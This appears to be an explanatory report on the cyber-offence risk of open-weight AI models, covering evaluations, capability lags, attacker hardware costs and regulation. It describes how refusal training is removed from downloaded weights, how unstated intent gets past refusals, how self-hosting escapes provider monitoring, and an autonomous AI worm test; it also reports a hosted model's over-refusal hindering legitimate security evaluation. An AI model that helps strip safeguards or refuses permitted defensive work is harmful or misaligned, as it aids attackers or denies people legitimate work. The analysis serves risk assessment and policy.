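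Unlike public release, theft gives the developer a chance to slow the transfer, because the files have to leave its own systems. IAPS points out that the weights of leading models often take up terabytes, so a limit on outgoing data could stretch a theft from days to months or longer. At 10 gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte file would take 200 days to copy, and by then the developer might well have a better model. The software that turns a model into an agent is much smaller and therefore harder to protect.

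Attackers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba did this, and Just Security describes similar campaigns disclosed in February 2026. The attackers' queries pass through the provider, which may notice them. Once the new model is running on private machines, the provider cannot see what people do with it. Outsiders also have trouble measuring how much ability such a model has gained.

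### No recall, no update, no ban

An open-weight release gives a model's weights to everyone who wants them, rather than to one group, as theft does. As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back. Z.AI took account of this by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, which let it change its mind at any point before it published the weights. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through a hosted service, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

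The developer also loses the ability to correct the model. A company that finds a flaw in a model it hosts can fix the flaw for every user at once. A fix for an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it, and an attacker who benefits from the flaw will keep the old version.

Bans don't work either, since a self-hosting attacker has no account to close. People who already have the model files can also share them, compress them or train them further. Some researchers are trying to put hidden marks in models so that investigators can trace a modified version to the original. Such marks are harder to preserve when people can alter the weights, and they would identify the model but not the person running it.

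This permanence is also one reason people want open-weight models. AISI counts it as a benefit that no provider can change or withdraw a model an organisation depends on, but attackers can rely on their models for the same reason.

A model's usefulness to an attacker can change after release, even though the released weights stay the same. It may fall as defenders repair the software flaws that the model is good at exploiting, or rise as attackers fine-tune the model or connect it to better tools. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that before releasing an open-weight model, developers assess the most a well-resourced attacker could do with it, not how it behaves with its original safeguards in place.

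## How well downloadable models carry out cyberattacks

Governments, research groups and AI companies have tried to measure what an attacker could do with the leading open-weight models. They give a model a hacking task in an isolated environment, where it can't harm anyone, and record how far it gets. Many of the tests involve exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw for purposes such as reading someone's files or taking over their computer. The best open-weight model of June 2026 got about a third of the way through a simulated attack on a company network. By October, its successor was producing exploits that worked against new releases of Firefox.

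### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026. It compared older closed models with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese models that looked likely to be the best open-weight models at hacking.

The study included 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as attacking a website or figuring out how a program works without its source code. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 called for one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. A model could make five attempts at each task and use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

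At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. But the study had only eight expert-level tasks, so it gives the least evidence about the skills an attacker would need against a well-protected target.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where experts have placed weaknesses along a path. One range, called The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

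On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the leaders in hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

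Together, the tests give an estimated lag of four to seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 gave an estimate of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. These prices are for hosted models, and someone who runs the weights privately pays for hardware and electricity instead.

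The ranges are easier than a real attack in several ways. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. The network has no defenders or security software, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI did not adapt its setup to each open-weight model, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate what these models can do.

### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

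The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so any filters on Z.ai's hosted service did not affect the results.

One of CAISI's main tests was ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the code that repairs the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for milestones that range from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released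 in April only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, reached 57.2%.

These results are weaker than some early accounts of GLM-5.2 suggested. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said the model rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent, at roughly half the cost. Z.AI itself placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. But CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test CAISI had written. Models may have seen the answers to public tests during training, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle an unfamiliar target.

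### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

GLM-5.2 held its lead for about a month. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable closed models.

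The institutes concluded that K3 can attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can run it repeatedly. If each run has a 10% chance of success, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). Runs are less likely to be independent on a real network than in a simulation, because a failed run may alert the defenders and ruin the next one.

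K3 was much weaker at developing exploits. The most serious kind lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. K3 produced no such exploit for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models produced one for 20 of them on average.

Z.AI's GLM-5.3, launched on 14 August, did much better at this work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained it specifically to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

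Independent evaluators agreed that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model so far, but most found a clear gap between it and the best closed models. In a test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

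Anthropic's results made the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview look smaller. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the company wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares Anthropic's counts with those CAISI published in September. In Anthropic's version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 other tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 completed none.

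CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a score of 61.1% on ExploitBench and the best American model 100%. On another test, ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%. These results differ from Anthropic's partly because Anthropic scored each attempt separately and counted only complete exploits, whereas CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial exploits. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best American score. The results are compatible because GLM-5.3 could nearly match Mythos Preview and still be far behind newer closed models.

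Vonk points out that Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open release. But one of Anthropic's researchers also tested the model on a practical task, having it attack a copy of a popular browser for a day. This took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

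Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3. The company's own early benchmark results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at developing exploits. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, but it compared general ability, and a model's lag in hacking can be quite different.

### Exploits for new versions of Firefox

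The research group Epoch AI used Firefox, which has about 200 million users, to test whether a model can attack software that people actually use, which laboratory scores don't show. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

The attack took advantage of the "patch gap", the time between Mozilla publishing the code that fixes a security flaw in Firefox and users receiving the update. During that time, anyone who reads the code can try to work out the flaw and attack people who still have it. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a closed model with strong hacking skills, so few attackers could do it.

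GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. For each Firefox version, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information available when that version came out. In one attempt, it identified a flaw from an upcoming fix and used it to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. The model investigated the crashes, gave up on approaches that failed, and added further stages until the page worked. Its fastest success took 12 hours.

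Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole project cost more than $100,000 because the researchers also had to build a realistic test environment and run preliminary experiments. A beginner with $1,000 could not simply have repeated their results. But a criminal group would pay the setup costs only once, and could then attack each new version for about $1,000.

The attacks on the most recent versions all depended on an additional, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. The researchers also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in a similar way and failed. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

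The researchers paid for GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Z.AI's own, and told the model that the task was a security exercise. Apart from that statement, their activity was indistinguishable from a real attacker's, yet no provider blocked it and the model never refused.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

To measure a capability lag, an evaluator takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first closed model that reached the same score, and counts the time between them. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which reached a level that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier. Because this lag measures how long open-weight developers took to catch up with a past model, it can't show how long they will need to match today's best one. AISI likewise said in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent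 jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A single test can be misleading, so evaluators often combine several. CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results. The probability that a model completes a task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. On CAISI's ability scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that gained 400 points would raise its chance on that task from 50% to about 91%. The method can compare models that took different tests, but it is less certain when there are few results. CAISI and AISI gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error because they had only its ExploitBench scores.

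*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) compares models on Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits. GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. It beat two leading closed models at finding known flaws but trailed them at exploiting those flaws, so an index with more tests of finding flaws would probably show a shorter lag.

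Evaluators also start counting from different dates. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's result as "today's best open-weight model" matching the top closed models of six to seven months ago. If Epoch counted back from mid-October, it placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of March or April. Four months before the model's August launch is also April, so the two estimates would largely agree, differing mostly because Epoch started counting two months later. If Epoch counted from August, the two estimates do disagree.

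Another approach is to measure how long a human expert would take to do the tasks a model can complete. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research did this with 291 tasks and found open-weight models about 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Lyptus also found that the length of task the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could at the same time.

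The Lyptus study also shows that a model's measured ability can depend heavily on how many tokens the test allows. GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens, and of 10.5 hours with ten million. An attacker may be willing to use far more tokens than an evaluator, so a test with a low limit can understate the danger from both open-weight and closed models.

Chance can make open-weight models' lag behind closed models look longer than it is. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result. Evaluators tend to test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more opportunities to pass early by luck.

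| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score | About 4 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Vonk | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber score | About 4 months |
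| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder | Open-weight models in general | Length of hacking task | About 5.7 months |

These figures only approximate the preparation time, which is the period defenders have before anyone can self-host a model with a capability first seen in closed models. That period ends when the weights become available, which may be later than the model's launch. Z.AI, for example, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Preparation time helps only defenders who know what is coming and can act on it. A software company with early access to Mythos Preview could use the months after April to repair its products, while a small firm without access could do little except keep its systems up to date.

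### Safeguards inside the weights

An open-weight model usually has some protection, because training it to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 this way and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but people who download the weights can run the model without those systems.

How often a model refuses depends heavily on how someone describes the task. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known prompts for getting around safeguards. But when CAISI asked it to develop exploits for ten of the flaws in ExploitBench, it never refused. The safeguards reacted more to stated bad intentions than to dangerous work, and an attacker has no reason to state bad intentions.

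The safety organisation SaferAI had similar results. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, and none of its biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. These refusals make Opus 4.7 much harder to misuse, but they would also frustrate defenders doing the same work for legitimate reasons. Hugging Face had this problem when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on its systems.

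Closed models have weak safeguards as well. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that could get around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost any subject. xAI and Google can at least fix their models, because they host them.

An attacker with an open-weight model doesn't have to find a prompt that gets past its refusals, because refusal training is easy to undo. The training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights, so someone who can change the weights can remove the refusals and keep the knowledge. For this reason, CAISI describes its refusal tests as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

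Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, and had no success against Claude with its safeguards on. Vonk notes that two of the three techniques are not possible through Claude's hosted service, so part of the difference comes from open access, not the quality of the training. In the most successful case, the altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did as well as the original on science questions. Other people had put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

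Researchers hope to build more durable protection into the weights. Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has no hidden knowledge for anyone to recover. Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. In July 2026, AISI judged that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several strategies could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination.

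Filtering hacking knowledge out of training data is likely to be harder than filtering out a narrow subject, such as how to make a biological virus more dangerous. A model that can find and repair flaws in software already has much of the knowledge it needs to exploit them, and developers want to sell models that are good at programming. An agent can also look up technical information that its developer left out of the training data. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to be better at finding flaws, partly because it wants defenders to use the model.

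### The dispute over harm

Showing that a downloadable model can build an exploit does not show that releasing it does serious damage. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected it to give attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all software, and predicted chaos.

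Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that these warnings had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, there would have been more security incidents, but the world would have been more or less fine. He expected open models to speed up an existing problem without creating a new kind of risk.

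Some other evidence from that time supported him. On 8 October, Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, linked to Epoch AI data labelled as showing that cyber incidents had been flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. But a month or two is a short time to judge a new capability, because attackers need to learn how to use a model and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

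Reports of critical flaws in widely used software then came in a wave that some people called "Black October". The flaws included one named PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service where programmers store and develop code. The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency security teams were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals, and hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars.

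In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revised part of his argument in response. He largely stood by it, but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe.

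The October wave is weaker evidence against open-weight models than it may appear. Reported flaws can be repaired, and defenders are also using AI to look for them. According to Fasano and colleagues, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Lambert does not establish which models people used to find the October flaws, or whether attackers exploited them first. He also does not treat the Binance theft as good evidence about AI, because cryptocurrency companies have a long history of hacks.

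Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The Firefox exploit would harm nobody until an attacker put it on a website and got people to visit. This is a fair objection to treating test results as a forecast of damage, but criminals already lure people to websites routinely, and it is among the easier parts of an attack. Getting a working exploit for an up-to-date browser used to be the harder part.

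The other main disagreement is whether defenders will gain as much from open-weight models as attackers do. Z.AI argues that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have advanced tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control those tools. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, though it also depends on people sharing models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the claim is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

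Papadatos's example shows why the same model could be a manageable problem for Mozilla, which can fix a flaw and release an update within days, but a serious one for an organisation that installs updates late. Lambert similarly distinguishes between technology companies having to work harder to keep people safe and public infrastructure failing. At the end of October, he thought the trouble was still confined to companies running large digital products but accepted that this could change.

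## How much hardware an attacker needs

The researchers who attacked Firefox paid other companies to run GLM-5.3, and those companies received every prompt. To do the same work privately, an attacker would need a machine that can hold the model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 usually run on a server with eight high-end AI chips, which costs $200,000 or more. A compressed copy fits in a desktop machine for about half that price. Much smaller models run on a single chip, and one of them has spread through a badly maintained test network without human help.

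### Fitting the model into memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in memory that the chips can read quickly. The memory needed is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion weights, so it needs 1,488 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, 744 GB at 8 bits, and 372 GB at 4 bits. Storing weights in fewer bits makes a model slightly less accurate, but the loss at 8 bits is usually small.

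Compressed copies are somewhat larger in practice than this estimate. NVIDIA's 4-bit version takes up about 465 GB, according to *zai-org/GLM-5.2*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models. NVIDIA compressed most of the weights to 4 bits but kept some parts of the model at higher precision.

The server also needs working memory, because the model stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The memory needed grows with the length of the text and the number of conversations the server handles at once.

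NVIDIA's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. The 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 leaves 384 GB of that for working memory, and vLLM's guide recommends this server as the standard setup. For the model's full limit of one million tokens of text, the guide recommends eight newer chips with 180 GB each. The 16-bit version doesn't fit on one server, but an attacker has little reason to use it.

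The 4-bit version fits in NVIDIA's DGX Station, a desktop computer with 748 GB of memory designed for this kind of work. TechRadar's *Supermicro just launched a $93,000 AI desktop* gives a price of almost $91,100 for one version in September 2026. In November, Leong (2026) reported in *HP ZGX Fury Packs 748GB RAM And NVIDIA GB300 Starting At $132,000* that HP's version starts at $132,000. These machines are slower than an eight-chip server, partly because much of the memory is attached to the main processor instead of the AI chip. The 8-bit version would leave only 4 GB free, too little for practical use.

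### What a server costs to buy and run

Finviz's *Nvidia Chips Fetch Record Premiums On China's Black Market* reports a price of about $27,000 for each H200 sold to China, or about $216,000 for eight, not including the rest of the server. In April 2026, The Next Web (2026) put the price of a newer eight-chip server, the B300, at about $550,000 in the United States and $1 million in China, where American export controls and a crackdown on smuggling had made the chips scarce.

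Hardware prices are unlikely to fall soon. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's largest customers expect to pay over 15% more for its AI servers from early 2027 because of memory costs. Old servers have also become more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China* reports prices of up to 600,000 yuan (about $82,000) for servers built around a chip from 2020.

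Such prices rule out most individuals, but not a successful criminal group, a company or a government. Owning one server is also too common to be suspicious. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese tenders and academic papers and found a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University who advertises that his laboratory owns eight H200s.

A server with eight H200 GPUs draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA. That is about as much as a powerful home charger for an electric car, though a busy server may draw it all day. An electricity supplier might notice the extra load in a small flat, but in a workshop or office it would look like any other heavy equipment.

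Attackers can also rent chips, which is cheaper at first but gives a compute provider an account to examine. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) describes a company that paid $13,200 a month for four chips. At that rate, eight chips would cost $26,400 a month to rent, and buying them would cost about eight months' rent.

The company in Downing's report ran a DeepSeek model itself, hoping to save money, but paid about twice its bill for Claude and more than DeepSeek would have charged for the same work. Hosting companies can charge less because they keep their chips busy by sharing them among many customers. An attacker with only occasional work therefore pays a lot to keep it private. Someone who used an H200 server for one attack a day over four years would spend about $148 per attack on the chips alone.

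### How long an attack takes

AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens for one attempt on its simulated company network. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* measured the speed of an earlier model of the same size. The research company SemiAnalysis found that each H200 could process 572 tokens a second while every user received an answer at 50 tokens a second. The total includes the text users send as well as the model's answers. On a server with eight chips, AISI's full allowance would take:

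100,000,000 ÷ (8 × 572) ≈ 21,900 seconds, or about 6 hours

The server would use at most 62 kilowatt-hours of electricity in that time, which costs perhaps $10. At the rental prices SemiAnalysis lists, the same work would cost between $59 and $99. These prices are far below what Downing's company paid, and they assume the chips are busy the whole time. AISI estimated $46 for a run through a hosted service.

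The six-hour figure assumes the server handles several requests at once, but one agent has to finish each step before it can start the next. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3/5.2* is a better basis for estimating a single agent's time. NVIDIA tested the models on recorded agent traffic, in which a typical request had 64,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. The server already had 90% of the input in its working memory from earlier steps. On H200s, the model took a little over a second to start answering and then produced about 57 tokens a second.

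At that speed, a typical request takes about eight seconds. If AISI's limit of 100 million tokens counts input as well as output, it would cover roughly 1,550 requests, which would take about three and a half hours. A real attack would take longer because the agent also has to wait for network scans and other programs to finish. NVIDIA ran 32 requests at once on 24 chips, so an attacker with a single eight-chip server could run about ten attempts in parallel, as many as AISI gave each model in total.

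An attacker could also run the Firefox attacks on one server. GLM-5.3 runs on the same hardware as GLM-5.2. If both models cost the same per token, the $1,000 spent on each successful attack would buy around two billion tokens at AISI's estimated price. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured, an eight-H200 server would need five or six days to process that many tokens, or less if it could reuse text already in working memory.

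Newer chips shorten these times considerably. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* reports 2,792 tokens a second per chip with a 4-bit version of GLM-5, so an eight-chip server would process 100 million tokens in about 75 minutes. For AMD's MI355X chip, SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.2 on MI355X* reports a cost of $0.04 to $0.056 per million tokens for agent work, or around $5 for 100 million. The MI355X test used coding agents and the H200 test used ordinary chat, so the difference isn't all due to the chip.

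### Why rules about training miss inference

Training a model like this is a much bigger job. GLM-5 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the model's weights. All of the weights have to be in memory because different tokens use different ones, but only about 40 billion take part in the calculation for any one token. vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5* says that Z.AI trained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token and inference takes two, so the totals are:

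- Training: 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 operations
- A 100-million-token run: 2 × 40 billion × 100 million = 8 × 10^18 operations

The main stage of training therefore took as much computing as about 850,000 attack runs. The estimate leaves out the later training that made GLM-5 a better agent and the extra computing needed to process very long texts, but neither would change the comparison much.

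Government rules on AI mostly focus on training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main ones. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and places extra duties on its developer. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Neither imposes duties based on how much inference someone runs.

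These limits made sense when the most capable models also took the most computing to train. An eight-H200 server would need about ten years to reach 10^25 operations, even at the peak speed NVIDIA advertises, which real training doesn't achieve. A developer who wants to finish sooner needs a large cluster, which governments have a reasonable chance of finding. But a server that ran GLM-5 for attackers continuously for a year would perform only about 10^22 operations, around a thousandth of the EU limit and a hundredth of the lower limit at which Seferis and Fist would flag a job.

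Even GLM-5's training may have stayed below the EU limit of 10^25 floating-point operations, since its main stage comes to about two-thirds of that. If later training took the total over, the resulting duties would still fall on Z.AI, not on people who downloaded the model.

Ansari describes several ways a model can become more capable after training. It can reason for longer, or make many attempts and choose the best. Developers can connect it to better tools, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. With more computing at inference, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26. This example is hypothetical, but a larger token limit also helped GPT-5.3-Codex in Lyptus Research's hacking tests.

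Regulators could write rules for inference instead. Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it, and finds that commercial companies already use the basic technology for 15. However, the assessment covers large commercial providers. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and treats privately run open-weight models as a gap in coverage.

Computing limits low enough to catch an attacker's server would also stop legitimate work. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) compared the computing needed for online fraud and disinformation campaigns with that needed for five ordinary uses of AI, including predicting protein shapes, transcribing calls and training product recommendation systems. Each ordinary use needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns.

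### Thousands of agents at once

The hardware an attacker needs ranges from a single server to a data centre, depending on how many agents they want to run. The table assumes three H200 chips for every four agents, based on NVIDIA's figures, and rounds up to whole servers. The costs cover only the chips, at $27,000 each.

| Agents working at once | H200 chips | Eight-chip servers | Maximum power | Cost of chips |
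|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 10 kW | $216,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 10 | 102 kW | $2.2 million |
| 1,000 | 752 | 94 | 960 kW | $20 million |
| 10,000 | 7,504 | 938 | 9.6 MW | $203 million |

These figures may be too high for a real operation. An agent that is waiting for a scan to finish isn't using the model, so another agent can take its place on the server. With B200 chips, NVIDIA handled 64 requests on 16 chips, a third as many chips per agent. The amount of hardware needed is also falling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

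On the other hand, the table leaves out buildings, networking and cooling. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. One server needs a well-ventilated room. A thousand agents would need industrial cooling and close to a megawatt, more than six times the average power used to train BLOOM. Ten thousand would need a site with its own large grid connection.

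A government could notice a site like that. Electricity companies keep records, builders apply for permits, and satellites can photograph cooling equipment and transformers. Chip sellers and customs officers may have records of large purchases, and some proposed treaties would make countries declare clusters above a certain size. But a model provider or cloud company would see no more of a 10,000-agent operation than of one running on a single server.

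Even a government would know little about what the data centre was for, since its power use and cooling might be the same if it ran customer-service chatbots. If that government is protecting the attackers, only a foreign intelligence service has both the means to investigate and a reason to act.

An attacker can make the operation harder to find by spreading it out. Servers that each run their own copy of GLM-5.2 have little need to be close together, unlike the machines in a training cluster. The same thousand agents can run on 94 servers in 94 offices, with each server drawing only about 10 kilowatts. An ordinary internet connection is enough for any findings the agents may need to share, such as a stolen password.

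Spreading the servers out would not hide the total purchase, but 752 chips are few compared with the legitimate trade. Chinese customers had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, according to Finviz, so 752 would be less than 0.04% of the total. Even the largest operation in the table would be a modest expense for an AI company. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 50 times the cost of the chips for 10,000 agents.

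### A worm that runs on one chip

Some attackers need far less than a server. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues), a study led by University of Toronto researchers, tested whether a small open-weight model could power a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of exploits, so defenders can stop them by fixing the flaws those exploits use. The researchers examined whether a model could inspect each machine and work out a different way in.

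The worm used an unmodified model from 2025 that fits on one NVIDIA A100, a chip with 80 GB of memory. It took over machines and ran further copies of the model on any suitable chips it found there. Machines without such chips sent their requests to those that had them. The worm didn't use a commercial AI platform, so there was no account to ban and no hosted model that could refuse its requests.

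The worm ran 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, for seven days each time and without human intervention. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. It also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, because its software could look up published information about those flaws.

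Over the 15 runs, the worm gained full control of a machine in 346 of 954 attempts, or 36%. The most common reason for failure was that the worm had found the right weakness but written faulty code to exploit it. It still spread widely because its copies kept attacking and failed attempts had no consequences on this network.

The researchers planted at least one exploitable weakness on every machine and installed no antivirus software, active firewall or other defences. In a real company, the worm would have to find the few vulnerable machines among many well-protected ones, and its repeated failures might give it away. The researchers also gave the worm nothing to help it hide. The experiment shows how well the model could attack weak machines, but not how far it would get in a network with working defences.

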